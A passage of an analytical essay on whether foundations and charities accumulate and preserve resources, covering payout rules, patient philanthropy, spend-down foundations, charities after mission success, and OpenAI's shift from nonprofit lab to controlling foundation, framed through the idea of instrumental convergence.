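Suppose two foundations each start with $100 million and earn 7% a year after inflation. One pays out 5% of its assets at the end of every year. Its assets grow 1.65% a year (1.07 × 0.95 = 1.0165), so after 50 years they are about 2.3 times as large (1.0165⁵⁰).

The other foundation makes equal grants for 20 years and then closes. The yearly grant that uses up the money exactly is:

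$100 million × 0.07 / (1 − 1.07⁻²⁰) = $9.4 million

| | Pays out 5% forever | Closes after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in year 1 | $5.4 million | $9.4 million |
| Grants in year 20 | $7.3 million | $9.4 million |
| Total grants after 20 years | $126 million | $189 million |
| Money left after 20 years | $139 million | $0 |
| Total grants after 50 years | $411 million | $189 million |
| Money left after 50 years | $227 million | $0 |

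The closing foundation gives 50% more than the perpetual one over the first 20 years. The perpetual foundation catches up in total giving in year 29, then pulls ahead and can keep giving indefinitely.

A 7% return is optimistic, though not absurd. Binfarè and Zimmerschied found that foundations earned an average of 9.18% a year from 1991 to 2016, when inflation was a little over 2%, but only 5.04% a year from 2008 to 2016. A foundation that pays out 5% a year needs to earn about 5.3% after inflation to keep its value, so it would slowly shrink at the 2008–2016 rate. Binfarè and Zimmerschied also found that foundations bought riskier investments when interest rates fell, especially those already spending close to the minimum. These foundations seem to have taken more risk to preserve their assets because they couldn't legally spend less.

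### The case for waiting

The perpetual foundation gives more money in total, but it may not do more good, because helping people may cost more in the future. For example, if vaccines and bed nets have already reached nearly everyone who needs them, saving another life will cost more. Waiting does more good only if investments grow faster than the cost of doing good.

The economist Philip Trammell is the best-known defender of what he calls patient philanthropy, which means investing money now in order to give more later. The 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do more good* opens with the example of $1,000 that grows by 5% a year and is worth more than $125,000 after a century.

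That growth would be no help if costs rose just as fast. *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* gives a reason to think that they usually won't. (RPTP is the rate of pure time preference, or how much less someone cares about welfare merely because it comes later.) The argument goes like this:

1. Investors choose between spending money on themselves now and investing it to spend later.
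2. If they cared equally about their welfare in every year, they would go on saving as long as a dollar invested bought them more welfare next year than it would now. With a 7% return, they would stop when the cost of welfare was rising by 7% a year.
3. But people are impatient. If they discount next year's welfare by 2%, they stop saving sooner, when its cost is rising by only about 5%.
4. A donor who cares equally about people now and later can therefore invest at 7% while the cost of helping rises at 5%, and do about 2% more good for every year of waiting.

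Over 50 years, the donor's money grows 29-fold and the cost of helping grows 11-fold, so the donor does about 2.6 times as much good by waiting. But if the cost rose by 8% a year, the donor would do 37% less good.

In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) concludes that on standard assumptions patient donors should usually invest most of their resources. Impatient donors can strengthen this conclusion because they tend to fund the best projects early, so an extra dollar does less good now than it will after they have spent their money. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) finds that patient funders alongside impatient ones often invest everything they have for long periods, and that they gain most, relative to their resources, when they have only a small share of the total funding.

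This is the strongest instrumental case for accumulation. A donor who cared only about other people could have good reason to save for decades while people in need went without. An outside observer would have trouble telling this donor from a hoarder.

### Reasons not to wait

The argument depends on the money eventually serving the same goal. A 2% chance each year that a fund loses its money, or that later trustees divert it to something useless, would cancel the 2% advantage of waiting. Galle's results suggest that the risk is real, since foundations change their behavior after their donors die.

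Giving now can also produce benefits that grow. A child who survives malaria may later earn a living and support others, and research done today may make future research cheaper. Donors should count these later benefits when they compare giving now with investing.

It's also hard to know how fast costs will rise. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* acknowledges that its model makes many idealized assumptions, and that nobody has a simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe) changes over time. If an important opportunity will soon disappear, its cost effectively becomes infinite, and no investment return can make up for waiting.

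Hansmann's objection that saving favors a richer generation applies here too. It amounts to claiming that doing good will cost more in the future. A patient donor could accept this and still expect investments to grow faster than the cost.

Patient philanthropy could justify much of the saving that foundations do, but it doesn't explain their spending very well. A patient donor would compare today's opportunities with later ones and might spend heavily when an unusually good one appeared. Most large foundations instead seem to start from the legal minimum of 5%. The law prevents them from being as patient as Trammell recommends, so a foundation that pays out exactly 5% could be extremely patient, but it could just as easily be following habit.

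### Founders who chose an end

Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, opposed perpetual endowments. He set up the Rosenwald Fund in 1917 and later directed it to spend all its money within 25 years of his death. The fund helped build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the segregated South. Rosenwald died in 1932, and the trustees closed the fund in 1948, nine years before they had to. They seem not to have put the fund's survival first, even though Rosenwald was no longer alive to watch them.

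Chuck Feeney, who co-founded a chain of duty-free shops, went further and gave away his fortune while he was alive. His foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies, spent $8 billion over about 30 years, according to Inside Philanthropy. It made its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020.

Founders may also close a foundation to protect its goals. In a survey reported in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *More foundations are speeding up giving due to global challenges*, a third of time-limited foundations said they wanted to achieve results in the founder's lifetime, and 43% hoped to make a bigger difference by concentrating on a few priorities. Another 14% feared that later generations would lose interest in philanthropy or steer the foundation away from the donor's wishes. Bostrom lists both preserving oneself and protecting one's goals as convergent means, but these founders had to choose between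 them. An agent that expects its successors to have different goals may do better to spend everything and shut down.

A closing date may not change much else about a foundation. Atlantic Philanthropies' *Perpetuity or Spend-Down* uses a 2003 survey of 850 foundations, 70 of which planned to close, and finds few differences in attitudes and practices between those 70 and the others. It suggests that the choice of lifespan mostly reflects the values of donors and trustees. If so, imposing a closing date on a foundation whose trustees don't want one might not make it behave like Atlantic.

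### The Gates Foundation's last 20 years

The Gates Foundation is the largest foundation to plan its own closure. Its first charter, in 2000, said that it would close several decades after the deaths of Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates. In May 2025, Bill Gates moved the date to December 31, 2045. In *My new deadline*, he writes that there are "too many urgent problems to solve" for him to keep money that could help people, and names Feeney as an influence. He expects the foundation to spend more than $200 billion by the closing date, twice what it spent in its first 25 years.

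The Gates Foundation has so far kept to its plan to close in 2045. Its 2026 budget is a record $9 billion. Lake (2026), in *Gates Foundation plans to give away $9 billion in 2026*, reports that the foundation will also cut up to 500 of its roughly 2,375 jobs by 2030 and limit operating costs to $1.25 billion a year. Those costs had been heading toward 18% of spending by the end of the decade, according to DevelopmentAid's *Gates Foundation sets $9 billion annual budget before 2045 closure*. If goal displacement had occurred, we would expect the foundation to protect its staff at the expense of its grants instead.

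The foundation is also narrowing its work. *Gates Foundation doubles down on foreign aid as U.S. government largely withdraws* (Beaty, 2026) reports that at least 70% of the foundation's money will go to preventing the deaths of mothers and children and controlling infectious diseases. The foundation will end a program on digital banking in poorer countries, which it expects to meet its goal by 2030, and one on poverty in the United States, which began only in 2022. It is still starting some large projects within its remaining priorities. *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers.

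Despite the closing date, the fortune may not be shrinking yet. In May 2025 the foundation had $77 billion, and Gates planned to give it about $107 billion more over time, according to PBS's *Bill Gates pledges remaining fortune to Gates Foundation* (2025). A $9 billion budget is about 12% of what the foundation already had, but only about 5% of that amount plus the planned gifts.

The foundation plans to keep spending $9 billion a year for five years, whatever the markets do, and more after that. If the combined $184 billion earned 7% a year, it would still grow to about $206 billion over those five years. The foundation would then have to spend about $23 billion a year to use it all by 2045. Gates's total estimate of $200 billion implies only about $10 billion a year, so he may be expecting much lower returns. If returns do reach 7%, the foundation will have to find good uses for much more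 money in its last years.

The Gates Foundation could make a case for spending more now. Rich countries have cut their aid budgets by tens of billions of dollars, which probably leaves more cheap ways to save lives unfunded. By Trammell's reasoning, a patient donor should give more when other donors withdraw, unless it expects them to stay away. In the foundation's *The road to 2045* (2026), its chief executive, Mark Suzman, argues that the cuts need not be permanent. If he is right, the case for spending now is stronger. But the foundation may doubt that it could spend much more without waste, and Bill Gates says that no philanthropic organization could fill the gap.

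Even so, a closing date limits accumulation in a way that the 5% payout rule doesn't. A foundation that earns enough can follow the rule and still grow forever. A foundation with a closing date can't use money after that date, so it has less reason to save as the date approaches. This works only if the people in charge keep to the date. Gates has already changed his foundation's date once, though he moved it earlier.

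### A foundation that controls a company

The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark also uses its wealth to control a company, Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes and obesity drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. The foundation owns about 28% of the company's shares but has about 77% of the votes, because some of the foundation's shares carry extra votes. The 1969 act generally bars American private foundations from holding more than 20% of a company's voting stock. The OpenAI Foundation also controls a company, though, because it is a different type of charity.

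An American foundation might want control of a company only to fund its charitable work. It is harder to tell whether this is true of the Danish foundation, because its statutes give it two purposes: to provide a stable basis for the companies it controls, and to support scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Control is therefore close to a final goal for the foundation, as well as a source of money for research.

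The foundation used its votes in 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly and its market value had fallen by more than half. In October the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors would leave because they could not agree with the foundation on how to renew the board. The directors wanted to add some new members and keep some existing ones for continuity, but the foundation wanted faster and more extensive change. In November shareholders elected a new board chaired by Lars Rebien Sørensen, who also chaired the foundation.

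Sørensen said that the old board had been too slow to recognize changes in the American market. By his account, the foundation used its power to protect the company that funds its grants, which plausibly serves both its purposes. Critics said that a dominant owner was removing directors whose independence protected the other shareholders. They also objected to the company and the foundation that was supposed to oversee it both being led by Sørensen, who had been the company's chief executive until 2016.

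The foundation and the company had close ties before Sørensen's double role. Sten Scheibye had also chaired both (Grønnemann, 2026, *Sten Scheibye indstiller karrieren som formand*), but at different times. Sørensen's double role gave the foundation more direct influence, though it already had enough votes to choose the board.

A foundation that wanted money only for research might prefer to sell many of its shares and spread the risk. Binfarè and Zimmerschied found that American foundations with a large part of their money in one company earned more, but not enough to make up for the extra risk. The Danish foundation's statutes forbid it to sell the shares that secure its control. Because the founders set this rule long ago, we can infer little from its refusal to sell about what its present leaders would choose.

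## Charities whose mission is accomplished

Some charities have a goal they can finish, which gives them a natural time to close even if no founder has set a date. If such a charity carries on anyway, instrumental convergence doesn't explain much, because Bostrom's agents preserve themselves to keep working on the same goal, while a charity like this gives up its goal to stay open.

One possible explanation is goal displacement, where staying open has become the goal. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term more narrowly, for officials who grow attached to following rules and forget what the rules are for. Robert Michels had earlier described something similar in political parties, and attributed it to leaders' interest in keeping their positions.

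The other explanation is that the charity's real goal was always broader than its stated one. People who fight one childhood disease may care about children's health in general, in which case their work isn't finished and the organization is still useful to them. Sociologists call it goal succession when an organization replaces a goal it has achieved with a new one.

Whether a new goal justifies staying open depends partly on what supporters would do if the charity closed. Suppose a charity raises $10 million a year and has just finished its work. If it closes, its donors will give $4 million a year to other charities and keep the rest. Staying open then does more good if the charity's new work achieves more than 40% as much per dollar as the other charities' work. If donors would instead give $9 million to other charities, the new work has to achieve more than 90% as much per dollar.

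### A polio charity after the vaccine

Franklin Roosevelt, who had survived polio, set up the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis with his law partner Basil O'Connor in 1938. According to Mawdsley (2016), donations from ordinary citizens paid for its work. Thousands of volunteers collected the money in a campaign called the March of Dimes, a name the charity later adopted. The foundation funded the development of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine and a trial involving more than 1.8 million children. On April 12, 1955, the head of the trial declared the vaccine "safe, effective and potent," according to National Geographic.

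Reporters asked O'Connor that day what the foundation would do next. In an oral history published by Columbia University, Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who campaigned for medical research, said he called mental health the greatest single problem facing Americans and told them the foundation was considering it. Lasker urged him to go ahead, but in 1958 the foundation chose birth defects and arthritis instead, and she didn't know what had changed his mind.

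O'Connor cited need, as we would expect from someone with a broad goal. But mental health, arthritis and birth defects have little in common with one another or with polio. The foundation's leaders seem to have decided to keep it open before they knew what it would do. That looks like goal displacement, though it could also be sensible if they thought a nationwide network of volunteers was too valuable to lose and would be useful against almost any disease.

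The sociologist David Sills studied the volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957), when the foundation had a successful vaccine but no new mission. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes the foundation's problem as what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion when they have done their job. Sills found that many of them saw the foundation as more than a polio charity. Some had joined because polio had affected their families, but others wanted to be good citizens or enjoyed working with their neighbors. He therefore expected the foundation could adopt a new goal without losing them.

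His findings give some support to both explanations. If volunteers wanted to help their communities, fighting a new disease would serve that goal as well as fighting the old one. If they mostly enjoyed taking part, they had a reason to keep the foundation going whether or not it was the best way to help anyone.

The foundation's work on polio wasn't quite finished in 1955 either. Few teenagers were getting the vaccine, so campaigners offered a signed photograph to any Elvis Presley fan club that could prove all its members were vaccinated, as Mawdsley describes. People already disabled by polio also still needed care. These were good reasons for the foundation to stay open for several more years, but they don't explain why it took up birth defects.

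### The Townsend movement

Francis Townsend, a California doctor, proposed in 1933 that the federal government pay $200 a month to retired people over 60, provided they spent it within the month. Huge numbers of older Americans joined local clubs to campaign for the plan. Congress never adopted it, but in 1935 it created Social Security, which offered much smaller pensions. Over the next 15 years the movement lost well over 90% of its members.

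The sociologist Sheldon Messinger studied what remained of the Townsend movement in 1955. He pointed out that the organizations a movement creates can stay intact after it loses momentum, and that few people had examined what they do then. The Townsend clubs turned increasingly to card games and other social events, and the national organization raised money by selling vitamins and other products under Townsend's name. Messinger concluded that the leaders' main concern had shifted from winning pensions to keeping the organization alive.

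This is a clearer case of goal displacement than the polio foundation, which found another serious problem to work on. A pension campaign might sell vitamins to pay for lobbying, but card games don't help pass a pension law. Still, the movement had not accomplished its mission. It had lost public support, partly because the government had met some of the need in another way, and members who still wanted $200 a month had no reason to think the work was over.

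The Townsend case also shows that an organization can survive without much power. The organization had lost most of its money and influence, and its leaders were trying to hold on to what was left.

### Freedom to Marry

Freedom to Marry had campaigned for same-sex marriage in the United States for 12 years when the Supreme Court legalized it nationwide in June 2015. The group announced almost at once that it would close. Its founder, Evan Wolfson, told Associations Now (2015) that it had been "created as a campaign" to reach one specific goal. Closing had been the tentative plan for months, according to a report carried by the radio station WEAA (2015).

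The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2015) reported that by October the group had shut its Washington office, switched off the "donate" button on its website and begun to let staff go. It spent its last months recording what it had learned. It gave its archives to Yale, took part in an oral history project at Berkeley and launched a website to help other movements, according to Dallas Voice. It closed on February 29, 2016.

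Freedom to Marry's leaders did not think gay rights were secure. Its closing statement, which Urban Milwaukee published, listed work the wider movement still had to do, including a federal civil rights bill and protections against discrimination in states and cities. The group could easily have adopted any of these as its next mission. Reason's *Gay Marriage Activist Group to Celebrate Victory by Shutting Down Forever* contrasts it with the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Campaign, which turned to such issues after the ruling, though both had already worked on them.

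A broad goal doesn't always favor keeping an organization open. When Freedom to Marry closed, its leaders gave up the organization's power, but much of what had made it powerful, including its staff's experience, stayed in a movement that shared their wider aims.

### Why one charity closed and another didn't

Freedom to Marry's donors who cared about other gay rights issues could switch to larger groups already working on them. It was probably closer to the charity in the example above whose donors would give $9 million elsewhere. The polio foundation depended on millions of small gifts, which volunteers collected in person for a familiar cause. If it had closed, many of its donors might have given nothing to medical research.

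Freedom to Marry's staff were also in demand, and other nonprofits hired some of them before it closed. O'Connor had led the polio foundation since 1938 and could hardly have found a similar role elsewhere if it had closed. The Townsend leaders had even fewer alternatives because their movement was shrinking.

The organizations also differed in their most valuable assets. Freedom to Marry's were its records and lessons, which it could give to anyone and which were at least as useful to other campaigns as to itself. A network of local volunteers is much harder to give away, because it depends on people knowing and trusting one another.

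Freedom to Marry had also said in advance that it would close, and Wolfson said it did so "as promised." Such a promise works much like a foundation's closing date, because donors and staff will notice if leaders break it. But charities can also close without one. The American Foundation for Equal Rights, which had fought California's ban on same-sex marriage in court, closed soon after the same ruling, a decision The Advocate (2015) called unexpected. Its founder, Chad Griffin, already had another job as president of the Human Rights Campaign.

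A less flattering explanation is that Freedom to Marry closed partly because its funding was about to disappear. Donors had given it money to win same-sex marriage, and it might have struggled to raise more after winning.

### Changing goals to survive

The idea that resources shape goals comes from resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). The argument runs roughly as follows:

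1. Organizations can't produce everything they need, so they depend on others for money, staff, customers and permission to operate.
2. Whoever controls something that an organization needs and can't get elsewhere has power over it.
3. The organization can reduce that power by finding other suppliers. If it can't, it has to do more of what the supplier wants.
4. When its circumstances change, it will change its activities, and if necessary its goals, in order to survive.

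Pfeffer and Salancik did not think a mission defines an organization. In their theory, a charity that finishes its mission will look for a new one that somebody is willing to fund.

This is almost the reverse of instrumental convergence, in which an agent keeps its goal and seeks resources to serve it. Both kinds of agent would raise money and try to survive, so we can tell them apart only when the money and the mission conflict.

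Tremblay-Boire's draft paper *Change Can Be Good* looked for such conflicts in a 2011 survey of 52 Canadian charities. At 15 of them, a funder had tried to impose a new activity or change an existing one. Only 3 of the 15 complied, and one of those later returned to its original structure. Others negotiated or refused. Charities may be reluctant to admit that they gave in, so the true number could be higher, but these answers don't suggest that charities will do whatever their funders ask.

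Tremblay-Boire also argues that a charity can reduce the risk of having to change its programs for one large funder by relying on many small ones, but it then has to write more applications and reports, which can take staff away from the mission.

*Taking Nonprofits at Their Word* (Berlan, 2013) is a larger study. It compared how 152 American nonprofits that work internationally described their purpose in their tax returns from one year to the next between 1997 and 2010. Berlan counted a change in wording if a nonprofit added, removed or replaced important language about its values, aims, activities or the people it served, and counted the change as substantive only if it altered what the nonprofit's mission allowed it to do.

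Berlan found 266 changes in wording, of which 131 were substantive. In a typical year, about 7% of these nonprofits made a substantive change to their missions. Some of these changes may just reflect a new person filling in the form. Other changes in mission never appear on the form. Berlan describes a nonprofit that moved from scattered, one-time projects to a permanent presence in particular communities without altering its mission statement.

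Berlan found little support for resource dependence theory, which he tested partly by checking whether nonprofits that relied on government money or on a single type of funding were more likely to change their missions. In the four nonprofits he studied in detail, change seemed to come from inside, when people who understood the mission in the same way formed coalitions and competed with those who understood it differently.

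Nonprofits also copy each other. *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions* (Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson, 2014) followed 155 charities in Minneapolis and St. Paul from 1980 into the 1990s. It recorded which charities exchanged information, staff, clients or facilities, and which managers knew people at other charities. A charity's mission statement tended to become more like those of the charities it had ties with. This could happen because charities learn from each other about needs they hadn't noticed or about new sources of money.

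Koch and colleagues also found that mission statements were good guides to what charities did. We would expect a looser connection if charities wrote their missions only to please funders.

So charities do change their goals, but the need for money explains less of this than Pfeffer and Salancik's theory suggests. The evidence is weaker for charities in danger of closing. Berlan's nonprofits were mostly large and well established, and his sample included only those that had filed tax returns for at least four years, so he would have missed many of the charities closest to closing.

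### How often organizations close

Three memorable cases don't show how often organizations outlive their purposes. Researchers have better data on how often government bodies close. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman began this work with *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), and Lewis challenged his answer in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002). Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, in *Death of international organizations* (2018), and Gray, in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), studied organizations that governments set up together.

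| Study | Organizations | What counts as an end | Share that ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | US agencies within executive departments in 1923 | The agency stops existing as a distinct unit | About 15% by 1973 |
| Lewis | 426 US federal agencies that began between 1946 and 1997 | Abolition, or a new name, location and function all together | 59% by the end of 1997 |
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 intergovernmental organizations that began between 1815 and 2005 | Dissolution, an expired treaty, destruction in war or a lapse into inactivity | 39% by 2015 |
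| Gray | International economic organizations since 1950 | No meetings and no visible activity | About 10% |

Kaufman made agencies look more durable than they are. He compared the agencies of 1923 with those of 1973, so he missed every agency that opened and closed in between. He also treated an agency as alive as long as it kept an unbroken boundary around its staff, even if its work changed.

Lewis avoided the first problem by following agencies from their creation. His data cover 6,550 agency-years and 251 closures, or about 3.8% a year. At that rate, half of new agencies would close within 18 years. But a closed agency's work often continues elsewhere. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it moved the remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives the example of the Council on Economic Policy,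 which began in 1973 and became part of another board a year later.

Estimates of how often organizations end depend heavily on what counts as an ending. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, reviewed 12 studies of government bodies. Some counted only full abolition, while others also counted mergers or even new names. By the loosest definitions, the Dutch air traffic agency "died" when the government changed "security" to "control" in its name. The share of organizations that ended ranged from 37% to 75% across the studies, though they also covered different countries and lengths of time.

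Most of these agencies closed for reasons other than having finished their work. Lewis found that an agency was about 67% more likely to close in a given year if the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when it was created. Wars and the way an agency was set up also mattered. Agencies created by legislation were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action, and agencies designed to be temporary were more than three times as likely to close as others. This last finding fits the idea that promising to close makes an agency more likely to do so, although temporary agencies also tend to have jobs that end.

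More than a third of the international organizations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data have ended, despite theories of why they would last. One theory she describes is that their staff refuse to become obsolete and keep finding new tasks, in a process of "infinite goal succession." Another is that member states have reason to keep an old organization because a new one would cost more to set up, but she found that states often create new ones when they could have reformed those they had. Organizations with several broad functions lasted longer than those with one narrow purpose, probably because they could turn to other work when one task disappeared.

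Gray adds a category between living and dead organizations. She counts an organization as alive if it meets at least once a year and makes some progress toward its goals. By this standard, about 52% of the organizations she studied were alive, and another 38% were "zombies," which still operated to some extent but achieved little. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, began as an economic agreement in 1988, and its full meeting in 2012 was its first in 18 years.

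A zombie organization is entrenched, but it has few resources and little influence, so it is poor evidence that organizations seek power. An organization that fails at its first goal can do well at a second. The Economic Community of West African States was founded in 1975 to free trade but never did much to achieve that. In 1990 it turned to security, and according to Gray it now has what many regard as the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa.

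Nonprofits seem to close less often than American government agencies. Glor (2013) compared published death rates for whole populations of organizations and found the highest average in the US federal government, followed by private companies, which leaves nonprofits with the lowest. In Minneapolis and St. Paul, 156 of the 229 charities that Koch's team first interviewed in 1980 and 1981 were still taking part in 1996. Even if all the others had closed, the closure rate would be only about 2.5% a year. Nonprofits in Berlan's sample made substantive changes to their missions at almost three times that rate, although they were mostly larger and worked abroad.

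Nonprofits therefore change their missions fairly often, as the polio foundation did. None of these studies separates organizations that had achieved their goals from the rest, so they can't show how often success leads to closure. Sociologists will probably never study a small charity that raises money for a playground, builds it and then dissolves, so closures like Freedom to Marry's may be more common than the famous cases suggest.

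## OpenAI, from research nonprofit to the largest US charity

The charities in the last section had to decide what to do when their work was over. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, instead kept raising its estimate of what its work would cost. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab with no products. By the end of 2025, the nonprofit held a stake worth about $167 billion in its own company. Its leaders published their reasons at most of the turning points, and usually said the mission needed more money, as instrumental convergence predicts. But all of these accounts are OpenAI's own, and some were written during a lawsuit, so we have to compare them with what the organization did.

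### A lab with no need for profits

In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who later became chief executive. Donors committed $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

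OpenAI's founders thought a lab that owed nobody a return would find it easier to keep to its purpose. In Bostrom's terms, they were protecting their goal, and they were willing to forgo investors' money to do so. This is almost the opposite of arguing that they needed more resources to achieve the mission.

The $1 billion figure was partly for show. Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wrote in an email that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless." OpenAI (2024) published the email after he sued. The nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

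The founders had assumed that progress would depend more on good ideas than on supercomputers. In early 2017 they began to calculate how much computing they might need to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They concluded that it would cost billions of dollars a year, far more than they could expect from donors.

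Musk agreed with OpenAI's leaders about the cost. In December 2018, after he had left, he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it." He later became OpenAI's opponent in court, so his agreement is better evidence than OpenAI's own account that its leaders really believed they needed that much. But it shows only that building AGI takes a lot of money, not that OpenAI had to be the one to build it.

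The founders also disagreed about who would be in charge. By OpenAI's account, they all agreed in 2017 that they needed a for-profit company, and Musk asked for most of its shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. The others refused, on the grounds that no individual should have absolute control. Musk withheld funding during the talks, so another donor, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries. Musk left the board in February 2018. By refusing him, the remaining founders risked their funding over a principle in the mission, but they also kept themselves in control.

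### The Charter

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter setting out how it would pursue its mission, which it now worded as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity." In it, OpenAI wrote: "We anticipate needing to marshal substantial resources to fulfill our mission." The argument behind this sentence has roughly four steps:

1. The mission is to make AGI go well for everyone.
2. Research on policy and calls for safety aren't enough to influence how AGI turns out, so OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities.
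3. Staying at the cutting edge takes computing and talented people, and both are expensive.
4. OpenAI therefore has to raise a great deal of money.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. A group that wanted AGI to go well could instead have concluded that it should do safety research, advise governments, or help the most careful developer, all of which cost far less.

The Charter also includes limits that a power-seeker would be unlikely to write. OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build beneficial AGI. If a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project." It described a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. An organization that wants power only as a means should behave this way. However, OpenAI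 kept the right to decide which rivals shared its values, so outsiders would have trouble showing that it had broken the promise.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI set up its for-profit company in March 2019. OpenAI (2019) wrote that it wanted to "increase our ability to raise capital while still serving our mission" and expected to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. That October, Altman told a conference that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably" (Fortune, 2019).

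The nonprofit controlled the new company, which capped returns for investors and employees. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

The nonprofit kept all its formal control, but most of the staff now worked for the company and could share in its profits, which became important four years later.

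The need for capital soon changed the work as well. In 2019 OpenAI said that it could do the most good by developing technology and "not commercial products," and hoped to work out how to make money only after it had built safe AGI. But by its own account, it had to show investors that it could earn revenue sooner to raise more capital, so it built its first product in 2020. ChatGPT followed in 2022. OpenAI (2024) later added that selling products taught it about safety in the real world and brought benefits to the public early. Both may be true, but the need for money came first. Pfeffer and Salancik's resource dependence theory predicts this kind of change.

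### The board removes Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman because he was "not consistently candid in his communications" with it, according to OpenAI (2023). The dismissal is the only major step whose stated reason had nothing to do with resources. Four directors remained, three of them independent and without shares. They said their job was still to advance the mission, however fast the company had grown.

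Altman returned as chief executive within days. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, attributes his return to a staff revolt. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, and he later regained his seat.

The board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive but couldn't run a company without employees. OpenAI had gathered staff and investors to pursue its mission, and they had become strong enough to resist the board responsible for that mission. An organization that acquires power may not be the one that uses it, because the power partly belongs to those who supply the resources.

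The mission may not have lost, though. The board gave few details at the time, and employees could sincerely have believed that the board was about to wreck an organization that was doing good. They also had a financial interest in the company's success, so we can't tell from their revolt which mattered more. Olson, a columnist, thinks that the new board is putting more pressure on the company to deliver returns to investors, and that another dramatic dismissal is unlikely.

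### The restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI wrote, "We once again need to raise more capital than we'd imagined." It said investors wanted ordinary shares and a less unusual structure. It proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. This corporation would run and control the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

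The nonprofit would therefore have become rich but lost its power over AI. The proposal would have ended its oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Critics objected in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that OpenAI's founders had chosen a nonprofit because it would have an enforceable duty to put the public before investors. They quoted Brockman as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it."

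OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring that October, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Taylor (2025), the board's chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives." The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the company, plus rights to more shares if the company's value rose enough.

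Investors gained the most from the new terms, because the caps on their returns disappeared. In exchange for its stake, the nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the caps. Whether this was a good trade depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose that the caps would have limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total:

| Total returns from the company | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
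|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In this example, the nonprofit does better with the stake than with its old claim if OpenAI becomes one of the most valuable companies in the world, but much worse if AGI is as valuable as the founders hoped. In 2019, OpenAI said that success would probably create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. If that was right, the nonprofit gave up a lot. But it can use shares well before AGI arrives, while the old claim might not have paid anything for decades, or ever.

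### What the foundation can do

A 26% stake would not normally be enough to control the company, but the foundation also has the sole right to appoint and remove its directors, according to Mondaq's summary of the Delaware agreement. If the foundation disliked how the company was run, it could replace the board, and the new board could replace the chief executive. The Novo Nordisk Foundation also owns a little over a quarter of the company it controls, but its control comes from extra votes.

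The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop the company from releasing a product. This gives the foundation considerable power over a leading AI developer, much more than it could buy with grants.

The foundation may still be reluctant to use this power. The agreement required only that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors not sit on the company's board. Directors who serve on both boards would be checking their own decisions. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the control "is illusory," because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company.

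The foundation's wealth gives it another reason to hesitate to stop a release. If stopping one cut the company's value by 10%, the foundation would lose about $14 billion it could have spent on medical research. Even directors who cared only about the mission would have to weigh that loss against the danger of the product. The link between the foundation's wealth and the company's value therefore lets commercial interests influence people who own no shares. Taylor presents the link as an advantage, since the foundation has more to give when the company does well.

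### $167 billion in assets and $41 million in grants

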